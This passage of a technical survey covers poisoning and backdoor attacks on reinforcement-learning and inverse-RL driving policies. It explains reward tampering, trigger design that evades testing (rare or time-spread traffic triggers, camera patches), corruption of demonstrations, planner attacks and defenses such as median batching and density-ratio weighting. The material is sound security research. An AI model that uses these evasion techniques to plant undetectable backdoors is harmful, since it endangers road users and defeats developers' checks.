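One experiment used a row of five positions with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move gave a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal gave a reward of 1. The attacker wanted the learner to walk into the wall at the left-hand end. If the false rewards are fixed, the attacker has to wait for the learner to reach distant positions through random exploration, and this wait can grow exponentially with the number of states. An adaptive attacker first rewards a route to the most distant target state, changes the learner's choice there, and then moves on to the next target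 state. The time then grows only polynomially if the attacker wants to change the learner's choice in only a few states and can change the rewards by large amounts.

In runs of 100,000 steps, the fixed attack, with a limit of 0.2, left the learner with a policy other than the one the attacker wanted for about 9,430 steps. The adaptive attack, with a limit of 1, reduced that to about 30 steps, and a version improved by RL reduced it to 13. The higher limit explains part of the difference, since 1 equals the learner's reward for reaching the goal. When the limit was 0.1, adaptive attacks had no advantage. An insider could perhaps read a driving policy's estimates during training, but a company that only supplies the simulator might never see them.

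### Attacking an unknown learner

Rakhsha and colleagues assume the attacker knows much less. It starts without knowing the environment or the learning algorithm, but it attacks a series of learners that train on the same task, such as autopilots for a transport system.

The attacker gives the first learners random rewards of 0 or 1, like coin flips. With these rewards no action is better than another, and a learner can establish that only by trying them all. If it hardly ever tried one action, it could not distinguish an environment where that action is slightly better from one where it is slightly worse, and would choose the wrong policy in one of them. That would contradict the assumption that it usually finds a nearly optimal policy.

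The attacker records what happens, works out which environments fit the data, and chooses reward changes large enough to work in all of them. Attacking the remaining learners then takes at most a chosen margin more effort than an attacker with full knowledge would need. The effort of exploration is spread across all the learners.

The result also requires every policy to visit every state with some probability. This is hard to satisfy in driving, since a policy that stays on the motorway never reaches a town junction. The first learners would also drive almost at random after training on coin flips, and a developer who tested them would surely notice.

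*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that needs only one learner and doesn't require the attacker to learn how the environment responds to actions. Whenever the learner departs from the target policy, the attacker replaces the reward with one so low that no future reward could make up for it. The total change to the rewards grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. However, the attack requires rewards with no lower limit, and a simple range check might detect a penalty far below any genuine reward.

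### When false rewards are not enough

If every reward must lie between 0 and 1, an attacker cannot make the learner adopt certain target policies. Rangi and colleagues prove this using an example with two states, two actions and two steps per episode, which translates easily into driving. A car is in a slow or a fast lane and can stay or change lanes. Staying earns 0.25 in the slow lane and 0.6 in the fast lane, and changing lanes earns 1 from either. The attacker wants the car always to stay in its lane, but can alter the reward only when the car changes lanes.

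A car that starts in the slow lane and stays there earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If it changes lanes once, the attacker can lower the reward for that step to 0 but no further. The car then stays in the fast lane and earns 0.6, which the attacker can't change because staying is the target action. Changing lanes therefore still earns 0.1 more than staying in the slow lane.

The attacker could succeed by giving a reward of −0.2 for changing lanes, if the system accepted it. Another way is to raise the reward for staying in the slow lane to 0.5, but this adds 0.25 every time the car obeys, so the total tampering keeps growing with the length of training. Rangi and colleagues override the action as well. Whenever the learner chooses to change lanes, the attacker makes the car stay and reports a reward of 0, both of which a compromised simulator could do. With this combination, an attacker can enforce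 any target policy without knowing the environment, and the total tampering again grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes.

An attacker may also be able to influence training without changing a reward directly. In *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023) study an attacker who controls another agent that the victim meets during training. Suppose two cars meet in a narrow street. The victim earns 1 if both pass on the same side, 0 if they choose different sides, and $r$ if it stops. An attacker who controls the other car and wants the victim always to stop can choose sides at random, so that the victim earns 0.5 on average whichever side it picks. This works only if $r$ is more than 0.5. Mohammadi and colleagues proved that, with more states, deciding whether such an attack is possible is NP-hard.

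*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) identifies which environments an attacker can poison with relatively little corruption of the rewards. It studies environments in which a list of features describes each state and action, and both the reward and the probabilities of the next state are linear in those features. The attack must make the learner follow the attacker's target policy in all but a shrinking share of episodes, while the total amount of poisoning grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

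Their test looks for a set of altered rewards that meets three conditions:

- The target action beats every alternative by a margin $m$ in every state that the target policy visits.
- The rewards for target actions stay the same.
- The weights on the features stay within a fixed size.

A standard optimisation program finds the largest possible $m$. The attacker can poison the environment cheaply if and only if that $m$ is positive.

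In the left-turn example, whether the attack works depends on the reward features. If yielding and going each have their own feature, the learner estimates the two rewards separately, so the attacker can lower one without changing the other. Now suppose there is only one feature, with a value of 1.0 for yielding and 0.6 for going, and the reward is that feature times a weight whose true value is 1. Keeping the reward for going at 0.6 fixes the weight at 1, so the reward for yielding must stay at 1.0. The largest possible $m$ is then −0.4, and the attack fails.

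The proof that a positive $m$ is enough uses the strategy from above, which keeps the true rewards for target actions and alters the others. The proof that a positive $m$ is necessary relies on the learner continuing to use its past data. If an attack succeeded with little total change to the rewards, nearly all of that data would come from target actions with true rewards. In the one-feature example, thousands of turns that each earned 0.6 would give a weight very close to 1, and the learner would again choose to yield. This second proof covers one learning algorithm, which fits its estimates with linear regression, so it doesn't guarantee that every learner would resist.

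Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues then tried the test on three standard control tasks, including a simulated running robot. The tasks aren't linear, so the team trained a network to find features that make them approximately linear. Each training run produced different features, so the same task could pass the test in one run and fail it in another. The team collected 100 passing and 100 failing cases per task. The attacker reached its goal in 97% to 100% of the cases where the test predicted a successful attack, and failed in 88% to 93% of those where it predicted resistance. The team warns that these results are for the learned approximations and that the predictions may not hold for the original tasks.

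The experiments behind these theorems used small grids and control tasks, not traffic, and there is little evidence from driving. One of the driving attacks in the survey by Demontis and colleagues uses false training rewards to send a car along a different route. False rewards also sent the Duckietown robot the wrong way down the road. The survey also describes an attacker who has no target policy and reverses the sign of some rewards. Learners that explored less were more resilient to this attack.

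### How a backdoor works

Testing will expose poisoning that changes the whole policy, because a car that turns in front of oncoming traffic will fail its tests. A backdoor avoids this by limiting the bad behaviour to observations that contain a trigger. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) distinguishes instant triggers, such as a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the corner of an image, from sequential ones, such as a particular series of actions over four steps.

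To plant an instant trigger, the attacker adds it to a small share of the training observations and gives a high reward whenever the policy responds to them with the chosen action. Training then raises the value of that action for observations with the trigger. The attacker leaves all other rewards unchanged, so the policy still learns to behave normally when the trigger is absent. A network can learn both responses because the trigger reliably distinguishes the two cases.

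The response an attacker chooses can be a single action or a whole policy. *UNIDOOR* (2025) gives the examples of a sharp turn at a critical moment and a car that drives to a hospital instead of a school, whatever route it takes. An attacker can also corrupt the policy only in certain places, without adding a trigger. Demontis and colleagues mention a car that always leaves roundabouts by the wrong exit. Testing roundabouts would reveal that fault, but tests may never include a trigger such as a patch or an unusual sequence of movements.

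The first backdoor for deep RL was TrojDRL, which Kiourti and colleagues published in 2020. During training, they placed a pattern in video game images and changed the action and reward whenever it was present. The trained policy then took either a fixed action or random ones when the pattern appeared. To use such a trigger against a car, an attacker would have to alter the camera image or put the pattern in the camera's view.

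### Triggers made of traffic

Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Stop-and-Go*, replaced the pattern with something another driver can produce. They attacked a controller designed to prevent traffic jams. When people drive around a circular track, small differences in speed can grow into stop-and-go waves, even without an accident or a bottleneck. One automated car that controls its speed well can smooth out these waves. The team trained such a car on one-lane and two-lane circuits in SUMO, the traffic simulator used in the junction attacks.

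The trigger is a particular combination of the positions and speeds of nearby cars. Wang and colleagues used traffic physics to choose combinations that could occur, and kept those that were hard to distinguish from genuine training data. They then retrained a normal controller on a mixture of genuine and malicious examples. In the "congestion attack", the trigger makes the car slow down and speed up so that stop-and-go waves return. In the "insurance attack", it makes the car accelerate into the vehicle in front.

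Without the trigger, the controller's total reward fell by at most 1%. A tester who looked only at the average reward would probably attribute the drop to normal variation between training runs.

A test drive can miss such a trigger. Suppose the trigger requires four measurements to fall within narrow ranges at once, and each does so 3% of the time in ordinary traffic. If the four are independent, they coincide in about one step in 1.2 million, or once every 34 hours at ten steps per second. A test of 500 episodes lasting 30 seconds each covers only about four hours, so it has nearly a 90% chance of missing the trigger. But 1,000 cars with this policy would together activate it by accident about 29 times per hour. An attacker who wants to stay hidden after the cars go into service therefore needs a much rarer combination.

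*Don't Watch Me* (Yu and Liu, 2022) made the trigger rarer by spreading it over time. The attacker drives near the victim and performs a short sequence of manoeuvres, and the trigger is the resulting pattern of changes in the two cars' relative positions. No single moment needs to look unusual. The policy needs memory to recognise this pattern, so it includes a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, and an attention mechanism, which weighs the importance of each nearby vehicle. Memory helped a policy resist false observations in the grid world described earlier, but here it makes the policy vulnerable to triggers spread over time.

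The policy receives the position, speed and heading of each visible vehicle and chooses among five actions: turn left, turn right, cruise, speed up or slow down. Its reward combines a penalty for crashing, a reward for speed and a term for following distance,

$$r_h = \log\frac{d_h}{1.2\,v}$$

where $d_h$ is the distance to the vehicle ahead in metres and $v$ is the car's speed in metres per second. The term is zero at a gap of 1.2 seconds, positive above it and negative below it.

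After the trigger, the policy learns from malicious rewards for a period that the attacker sets. Yu and Liu keep these rewards close in value to the genuine ones, which makes them harder to detect. For example, the distance term normally gives −0.69 for a gap of 12 metres at 20 metres per second. If an attacker reversed the sign after the trigger, the car would earn 0.69 for tailgating. A safe gap of 48 metres earns the same reward in normal driving, so a check for unusually large or small rewards would miss the change.

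The attack succeeded more than 98.5% of the time in three driving scenarios, and the policy's normal performance changed by no more than 3.1%. The detection methods the team tried did not find the backdoor. Most of those methods come from image classification and examine one input at a time, so they are poorly suited to a trigger that exists only in a sequence of inputs. The main results don't include a collision rate, and an activated backdoor doesn't necessarily cause a crash.

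*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) attacks end-to-end driving policies trained by offline RL, in which the policy learns from stored recordings instead of driving in a simulator. The trigger is a coordinated manoeuvre by two or more vehicles, described in temporal logic, a formal language for specifying the order of events. The attack worked with three triggers, on three tasks and against three learning algorithms. With the same share of poisoned data, a trigger in which one vehicle braked while another overtook was less effective than a simpler one because it demanded closer coordination. The backdoor also did more harm to normal driving in difficult environments, which might help testers detect it, although they would need a clean policy for comparison.

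Physical tests have begun with a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot3. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) note that real policies often combine several sensors, so an attacker who controls a patch in the camera image controls only part of the policy's input. They used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce a range of printable patches for varying conditions. On the robot, these patches activated the backdoor more reliably than earlier methods did, without impairing its normal task performance. This makes a printed trigger for a car plausible but doesn't show that one would work, because driving a car involves higher speeds, longer viewing distances and other traffic.

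### Who could corrupt the training

Each of these attacks requires access to the training of a policy, and several groups might have it.

| Source of access | What the attacker could change | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator supplier | Rewards, the effects of actions and the behaviour of simulated traffic | The developer can compare the simulator with its own logs |
| Supplier of data or a trained policy | Recordings, stored rewards or the policy itself | Later training may weaken the backdoor |
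| Insider | Reward code, training data and checks | Other staff may review the changes |
| Fleet-update channel | Recordings sent by cars, or the new policy sent to them | Data filters and checks on the update |

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give an untrusted simulator as a practical example of the threat they study. *PNAct* (2025) considers a user who pays another company to train a policy, or downloads one, and either deploys it directly or trains it further. In this case, the attacker controls all of the original training and can test the backdoor before handing over the policy.

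A data supplier has less control, but the position is more useful to an attacker in offline RL because the rewards are part of the stored data. Corrupted recordings can also cause inverse reinforcement learning to infer the wrong reward. Where another AI model helps to score the policy, as at NVIDIA and Waymo, whoever supplies or trains that model can influence the reward without altering the simulator.

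Cars send recordings to the developer and receive policies from it. A driver can influence the recordings, as in the Chinese fleet that learned from human takeovers, but can't choose how the developer uses them. Someone who can replace a policy on its way to the cars has much more power, because they can install one that already has a backdoor without poisoning the training. These routes come from researchers' threat models, and the studies don't report anyone using them against a vehicle manufacturer.

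### False rewards and badly designed ones

A policy can also go wrong without an attacker if its developers choose the wrong reward, as NVIDIA's policy did when its reward depended only on its explanations. A mistake and an attack may make the car behave the same way but can leave different evidence.

A developer can check whether an attacker changed rewards before they reached the learner by recomputing a sample of them from the recorded states and actions and comparing the results with the training log. A poor reward function alone would not cause a mismatch. Detecting a backdoor requires a large sample, because the attacker may have changed very few rewards. The check fails if the simulator reports false states, for example by recording a collision as a near miss.

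It also does not detect an insider who edits the function. Suppose someone changed the weight on collisions in Motional's planner from 10 to 0.1. In the earlier example, one step in collision would then be penalized only as much as 5 steps of driving below the speed limit, instead of 500. An engineer could make this change by misplacing a decimal point, or an attacker could make it deliberately, and the rewards in the log would match the function either way. Only the history of the code, and perhaps the person who changed it, could reveal whether the change was deliberate.

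Poor reward design can also make an attack easier. Zhang and colleagues' lower threshold, the largest change that is certain to be harmless, is proportional to the gap in value between the best action and the next best. If yielding is better than going by only 0.04 instead of 0.4, the threshold falls from 0.002 to 0.0002. They suggest designing rewards so that good and bad actions are far apart in value. Multiplying every reward by ten would widen the gap, but would help only if the attacker's changes didn't grow by the same factor.

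## How inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward, and how corrupted demonstrations change it

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from recorded driving instead of having an engineer write it, so an attacker can corrupt the reward by changing the recordings. The effect depends on both the attacker's share of the recordings and how many recordings determine each part of the reward. A few false recordings can be enough to corrupt the parts that cover rare situations.

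### From recordings to a reward

Most current methods build on maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008 and which Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, set out in detail. It describes each trajectory $\xi$ by a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the smallest gap to another car, the time taken and the hardest braking. The reward is a weighted sum of the features:

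$$R(\xi) = \theta^{\top}\phi(\xi)$$

People don't always choose the best trajectory, so the method assumes that they choose better ones more often:

$$P(\xi \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp\big(\theta^{\top}\phi(\xi)\big)}{Z(\theta)}$$

$Z(\theta)$ is the sum of the exponentials over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one trajectory's reward is 1 higher than another's, a driver is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it. The method is called maximum entropy because, of all the probability distributions that reproduce the recorded average features, this one spreads the probability most evenly.

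Training looks for the weights that make the recordings most probable. The average log-probability of the recordings is $\theta^{\top}\bar\phi - \log Z(\theta)$, where $\bar\phi$ is their average feature list. The derivative of $\log Z(\theta)$ is the average feature list that the model itself predicts, so the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L = \bar\phi - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}[\phi]$$

If the recorded drivers leave longer gaps than the model predicts, training raises the weight on gaps. It stops when the recorded and predicted feature averages match. With fixed features, the recordings affect the weights only through their average features, $\bar\phi$, which makes the effect of tampering easy to calculate.

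### Neural rewards and GAIL

A neural network can replace the hand-chosen features, or compute the whole reward from raw observations. $Z(\theta)$ is hard to compute because it requires a sum over every possible trajectory. *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (Zhu and Zhao, 2021) explains that many early methods also had to solve a complete planning problem after every change to the weights. Later methods estimate the sum from samples.

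*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how Finn and colleagues turned the estimate into a contest between two networks. A generator produces trajectories, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a trajectory is a recording:

$$D(\xi) = \frac{\exp(R(\xi))/Z}{\exp(R(\xi))/Z + q(\xi)}$$

Here $q(\xi)$ is the probability that the generator produces $\xi$. The discriminator can improve only by improving $R$, so training yields a reward as well as a driving policy.

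Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) keeps the contest but lets the discriminator take any form. The policy $\pi$ and the discriminator $D$ solve

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{experts}}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))]$$

The policy earns a high reward for actions that the discriminator classifies as human. This reward is useful only while the policy drives differently from the experts. If experts and policy take action $a$ in state $s$ with frequencies $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$, the best possible discriminator outputs $\rho_E/(\rho_E+\rho_\pi)$. Once the frequencies match, this output is ½ for every action, good or bad, so the developer has a policy but no reward to reuse on other roads.

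False demonstrations also affect GAIL, because its discriminator learns to classify them as human driving and its policy learns to match the mixture of real and false demonstrations. Resistance to disturbances is a separate question, and *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) finds few systematic comparisons of GAIL and behaviour cloning on it.

Some recent work uses the term IRL more loosely. *IRL-VLA* (2025) trains a reward model to predict nine human-designed scores, including ones for collisions and obedience to traffic lights. An attacker would probably have to falsify the scores or the data behind them to corrupt that reward, since the model does not infer it from drivers' choices alone.

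### Many rewards fit the same driving

*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) notes that infinitely many reward functions explain any optimal policy. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best action unchanged, and a reward of zero everywhere makes every action equally good. Maximum-entropy IRL rules out both because either would change the predicted probabilities. Some ambiguity remains that can matter for driving, although Zhu and Zhao credit maximum-entropy IRL with removing it.

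Suppose a car must stop at a junction. One possible reward scores outcomes, giving −1 for entering the junction and −0.2 for the discomfort of braking hard. Another scores actions. On a dry road, gentle braking is enough to stop the car, and the two rewards agree exactly. On a wet road, only hard braking stops it.

| Action | Dry, outcomes scored | Dry, actions scored | Wet, outcomes scored | Wet, actions scored |
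|---|---|---|---|---|
| No braking | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Gentle braking | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Hard braking | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Recordings from dry roads, however many there are, cannot distinguish a reward for outcomes from a reward for actions. On a wet road, a planner that uses the reward for outcomes brakes hard, while a planner that uses the reward for actions brakes gently and slides into the junction. If an attacker supplies the only wet-road recordings and they show gentle braking, training will favour the wrong reward. A developer who tests the result only on dry roads will find nothing unusual.

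*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) describes the remaining ambiguity more generally. For any function $h$, adding $\gamma h(s') - h(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ doesn't change the best policy, because the added terms cancel along the route. But the learned reward may come to depend on which next states were typical in training, and then it can fail where the car responds differently. Adversarial IRL, a relative of GAIL, learns $h$ with a separate network. This can recover the true reward up to a constant if that reward depends only on the state.

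They prove that this works under a condition on how states lead to one another. The condition fails, for example, if driving situations split into groups with no route between them. They also show that it almost always holds for large problems with randomly drawn transition probabilities, but such problems are not much like a road network. They attribute poor transfer in practice to unstable RL training.

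### The effect of replacing some demonstrations

Suppose an attacker replaces a share $\alpha$ of the demonstrations, chosen at random. If the genuine ones have average features $\bar\phi_E$ and the false ones $\bar\phi_A$, training now aims for

$$\bar\phi' = (1-\alpha)\bar\phi_E + \alpha\bar\phi_A = \bar\phi_E + \alpha(\bar\phi_A - \bar\phi_E)$$

The target moves in proportion to the share replaced. The weights do not, as a simple case shows.

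A driver on a slip road faces a short gap in the traffic and can merge or wait. The only feature is 1 for merging and 0 for waiting, so the probability of merging is

$$P(\text{merge}) = \frac{e^{\theta}}{1+e^{\theta}} = \text{sigmoid}(\theta)$$

If experts merge 10% of the time, training gives $\theta = \ln(0.10/0.90) = -2.20$. If the attacker replaces 5% of the demonstrations with merges, the share of merges becomes 0.95 × 10% + 5% = 14.5%, and $\theta$ rises to −1.77. The table also includes a more dangerous gap that experts merge into only 1% of the time.

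| Share replaced with merges | $\theta$ if experts merge 10% of the time | $\theta$ if experts merge 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −2.20 | −4.60 |
| 5% | −1.77 | −2.76 |
| 20% | −0.94 | −1.34 |
| Share above which merging is preferred | 44.4% | 49.5% |

The learned reward favors merging over waiting only if the attacker controls nearly half of the data. If the attacker controls 20%, a planner that always picks the option with the higher reward would still wait every time. A policy that samples actions from the learned probabilities, however, would merge more often with even a small share of corrupted data.

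Real rewards have other terms, however, so a smaller change can alter the decision. Suppose each second of delay reduces the reward by 0.5. With the original weights, the car accepts a delay of up to 4.4 seconds to avoid the 10% gap and 9.2 seconds to avoid the 1% gap. After the attacker replaces 5% of the demonstrations, these limits fall to 3.5 and 5.5 seconds.

The weight for the more dangerous gap moves further because experts hardly ever merge there. For a small change to a single feature,

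$$\Delta\theta \approx \frac{\alpha(\bar\phi_A - \bar\phi_E)}{\mathrm{Var}(\phi)}$$

The variance is 0.09 when experts merge 10% of the time and 0.0099 when they merge 1% of the time. The formula predicts a change of 0.5 in the first case, where the actual change is 0.42, and 5 in the second, where it is 1.84. It is therefore inaccurate for large steps but gets the direction right. The easiest weights to move are those on actions that good drivers almost never take, which include many dangerous ones.

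Physical limits also restrict the attacker. Suppose drivers follow at an average distance of 2.0 seconds and the attacker controls 5% of the recordings. The false drivers can easily raise the average to 2.2 seconds by following at 6 seconds, but lowering it to 1.8 would require following at −2 seconds, which is impossible. With this feature, an attacker can make the car much more timid but only slightly more aggressive.

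### Rare situations and shared weights

Now suppose the dataset contains only ten recordings of merging past a stationary fire engine, and the reward has a separate weight for that situation. The driver merged in one recording and waited in the other nine. All other recordings have a value of zero for this feature, so they don't affect its weight. If an attacker adds nine merges, there are ten merges and nine waits, the weight rises from −2.20 to 0.11, and the car becomes more likely to merge than to wait. Those nine recordings would make up less than 0.001% of a dataset of a million.

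A shared weight prevents this. If the same weight applies to both the fire engine and 10,000 ordinary merges, nine false recordings move it only from −2.20 to −2.19. But an attacker who replaces 5% of the ordinary recordings now also changes what the car does beside the fire engine, even if all ten recordings made there are genuine.

Designers can combine the two by adding a correction $c$ for the rare situation to the shared weight, and subtracting a penalty of $\lambda c^2/2$ from the total log-probability of the recordings. The attacker then needs more than about $8 + 4.4\lambda$ added merges to reverse the preference, which means 13 if $\lambda$ is 1 and 30 if $\lambda$ is 5. The penalty also makes the car learn less from genuine exceptions. With $\lambda = 5$, it would still prefer to wait even if all ten drivers had merged. In a neural network, the degree of sharing depends on how similarly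 the network represents the situations, so a developer can't directly calculate how many false recordings would reverse the preference.

### The few direct attacks

Few published studies attack IRL directly, and none appears to test corrupted demonstrations on an IRL driving planner. The calculations above follow from the method's equations, not from measurements in a car or a traffic simulator.

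The one close match is a small experiment by Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. Two people each demonstrate one trajectory to a robot, which pools them, applies maximum-entropy IRL and then maximises the inferred reward. The second person knows the first trajectory, $\xi^1$, and wants the robot to act on the second person's own weights, $w$. Since each person supplies half of the data, the second should aim for the features

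$$\phi(\xi^2) = 2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi \mid w] - \phi(\xi^1)$$

This is the mixture formula with $\alpha$ = ½, solved for the false demonstration. The second person exaggerates to cancel the first person's influence. An optimisation program balances this aim against the reward the second person gives up by not demonstrating their preferred route.

Fickinger and colleagues tried this on a 5-by-6 grid with three features. When the first person had similar preferences, the second did best by demonstrating honestly. When the first person cared only about a feature that was worthless to the second, the program found a misleading route that was better for the second person. A demonstration can therefore manipulate maximum-entropy IRL, although two people on a grid are a much simpler case than a fleet of cars.

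They also prove that, in a simpler setting, people no longer benefit from giving a misleading demonstration if they have to act on their false preferences often enough. In driving, this deterrent would apply to someone who has to cut into short gaps in real traffic to produce false recordings, but not to someone who edits stored files.

Brown and Niekum studied how few demonstrations are enough to teach a task. Each recorded choice limits the possible weights. If a driver waits, for example, the expected features of waiting must score at least as high as those of merging. Their algorithm picks the choices that exclude the most alternatives. In random 9-by-9 grids with eight features, about 17 chosen examples were enough for the learner to act correctly in more than 99% of cells. These examples were honest and the learner had no others, but the result suggests that an attacker who selects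 all of the data needs very little of it. Brown and Niekum give the study of poisoning as one reason for their work.

They also designed a learner that assumes its teacher has picked informative examples, so it draws stronger conclusions from each one. That assumption would probably give a malicious teacher more influence.

Behaviour cloning provides evidence closer to driving. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in a policy for CarRacing, the top-down driving simulation used in the roadside-pattern attack. They added a 3-by-3-pixel red patch to 5% of the images in which the demonstrator accelerated, or 2.31% of the dataset, and left every action unchanged. The poisoned policy accelerated in 96% of test images with the patch, compared with 31% for a clean policy. Without the patch, its average score was 839,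 compared with 841 for the clean policy.

They then showed the patch at 100 steps per drive. Showing it at random steps lowered the score only from 833 to 795. When they waited until the policy was almost certain to take a different action, the average score fell to −4,732, though with a standard error of 1,179. A less conspicuous patch of random noise lowered the score from 858 to 577.

Because the demonstrated driving was all genuine, a check for bad driving would find nothing. A reward based on a short list of distances and speeds could not respond to a patch in the images, but a neural reward computed from those images might give the patch its own weight, as it would another rare situation. This is an inference, because Kalra and colleagues tested only behaviour cloning. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) studies the poisoning of systems that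 learn from people's comparisons between behaviours.

### Repairing the training data

The tested repairs are for imitation learning, and it isn't clear that they would work for IRL. *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) uses a median because an average is easy to corrupt. The method randomly divides the demonstrations into small batches, computes the training error for each, and learns from the batch with the median error. If the attacker controls a share $\epsilon$ of the data, limiting each batch to $1/(3\epsilon)$ samples ensures that at least two-thirds of the batches contain no false samples. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, performance barely changed with up to 20% of the data corrupted, while ordinary behaviour cloning failed badly.

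Their definition allows the attacker to control up to half of the data. But if the attacker controls more than a third, the limit on batch size falls below one sample, so the guarantee can't apply.

Using the same median of batch averages for IRL's features could make the estimates less accurate. With 5% corruption, a batch holds six demonstrations. If experts merge 10% of the time, more than half of all clean batches contain no merges, so the median is 0. After the attack, the median batch contains one merge, which raises the median to 17%, while the ordinary average rises only from 10% to 14.5%. The median was wrong even before the attack because it discarded honest but uncommon behaviour.

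Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, rely on a small set of demonstrations that someone has checked. A discriminator learns to distinguish the checked set from the main dataset, and its output $d(\tau)$ for a trajectory $\tau$ gives the weight of that trajectory in training:

$$w(\tau) = \frac{d(\tau)}{1-d(\tau)}, \quad \text{limited to between 0.001 and 2}$$

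With a perfect discriminator, the ratio is the frequency of such a trajectory in clean data divided by its frequency in the main dataset. In the merging example, merges would receive a weight of 0.10 / 0.145 = 0.69 and waits 0.90 / 0.855 = 1.05. These weights bring the share of merges back to 10%, even though the discriminator can't identify which merges are false. IRL should be able to use the same weights to compute $\bar\phi$.

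The repair works least well in situations with few recordings, where an attacker also needs to corrupt the fewest. If the checked set is a fifth the size of the dataset, it contains about two recordings of the fire engine, which is too few to estimate how often drivers really merge there.

Pandian and Baheri tested the method on four simulated robots and corrupted the rewards, states, transitions or actions. The method kept more than 80% of its original performance with up to 60% of trajectories corrupted, while ordinary behaviour cloning lost roughly 0.8% for each 1% of corruption. Their guarantee is independent of the level of corruption only if the upper limit on weights is at least $1/(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the corrupted fraction. A limit of 2 therefore covers corruption of up to 50%.

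Some of the results beyond that point are hard to explain. When every trajectory had noise in its actions, the weighted method still scored above 10,000 on HalfCheetah, compared with about 2,500 for ordinary cloning. The weighting had no clean trajectories to favour, because the checked set only guides the weights and doesn't train the policy. The corruption in these tests was random or followed a fixed rule, but an attacker who knew about the discriminator could design trajectories that resemble the checked ones.

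Both repairs leave open what to do with a long recording that is mostly good. Dasgupta (2023), in *Divide and Repair*, cuts each demonstration into equal parts and compares each part with clean examples using two measures. The first is how often the two visit the same states and take the same actions. The second is the Fréchet distance, which compares the shapes of two paths while respecting the order of their points. A classifier combines these measures to accept or reject each part, so the developer can discard a false merge of a few seconds and keep the rest of the drive.

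Dasgupta tested this on LunarLander, a simple game, and found that it kept false demonstrations from degrading the learned policy. An unusual part of a demonstration can still pass if it earns nearly as much reward as the clean example. That exception would be hard to apply in IRL because it depends on the reward, which IRL has to infer from the demonstrations.

Even without an attacker, pooling recordings from drivers with different preferences can create accidental correlations that end up in the reward. Ovinnikov and colleagues address this by favouring a reward that explains good driving equally well for every source. Their method might also limit the influence of one malicious source, provided the developer knows which recordings came from where, but they tested it under changed dynamics and not under attack. They also warn against training for the worst-fitting source, a common way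 to make a model robust, because this can fit the reward too closely to an unrepresentative source. If an attacker had supplied that source, such training would give the false recordings more influence.

### Misleading the planner while the car is moving

An attacker can also falsify the features that the learned reward scores, without changing the reward itself. Suppose the reward subtracts 3 for each second that a gap falls short of 2 seconds, and 0.5 for each second of delay. Merging into a gap of 1 second scores −3, and waiting 4 seconds scores −2, so the car waits. If the attacker makes the gap appear to be 1.4 seconds, merging scores −1.8 and the car merges. Any reported gap above 1.33 seconds has the same effect, so at 25 metres per second the attacker needs to exaggerate the gap by about 8 metres.

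An error changes which trajectory the planner chooses only if it changes the candidates' scores by different amounts. If the planner receives a lane centre half a metre too far to the right, the best-scoring trajectory also moves half a metre to the right. If the planner uses a cost map, a grid that assigns a cost to each patch of road, lowering the cost of a strip beside the kerb can move the chosen trajectory towards that strip.

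This is an inference from how such planners work, because nobody seems to have published the experiment with a reward trained by IRL. The nearest test is *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026), which attacked four planners that use neural networks to score a fixed set of trajectories and choose the one with the highest score. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) describes similar planners that turn scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula as maximum-entropy IRL, so their design is close to that of a planner with an IRL reward, though their training differs.

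Picking the trajectory with the highest score gives no useful gradient, as with a Q-network's choice of action. Bouzidi and colleagues therefore replaced this step, for the attack only, with an average of the trajectories weighted by their scores. They used PGD to push this average forwards, sideways or into sudden braking, changing each pixel of the front camera image by at most 8/255. They also optimised a single patch for all scenes and pasted it onto images of nearby vehicles. The table shows the share of scenes in which the chosen trajectory caused a collision.

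| Planner | Original image | Altered image | Without patch | With patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 50.7% | 9.3% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 45.0% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 25.8% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

An attack with the same pixel budget, but designed only to distort the network's internal representation of the scene, left DiffusionDrive's collision rate at 1.0%, so the damage came from targeting the choice of trajectory. GTRS-Dense, which also scores predicted collisions and road boundaries, was the most robust to the altered images, but its collision rate still tripled.

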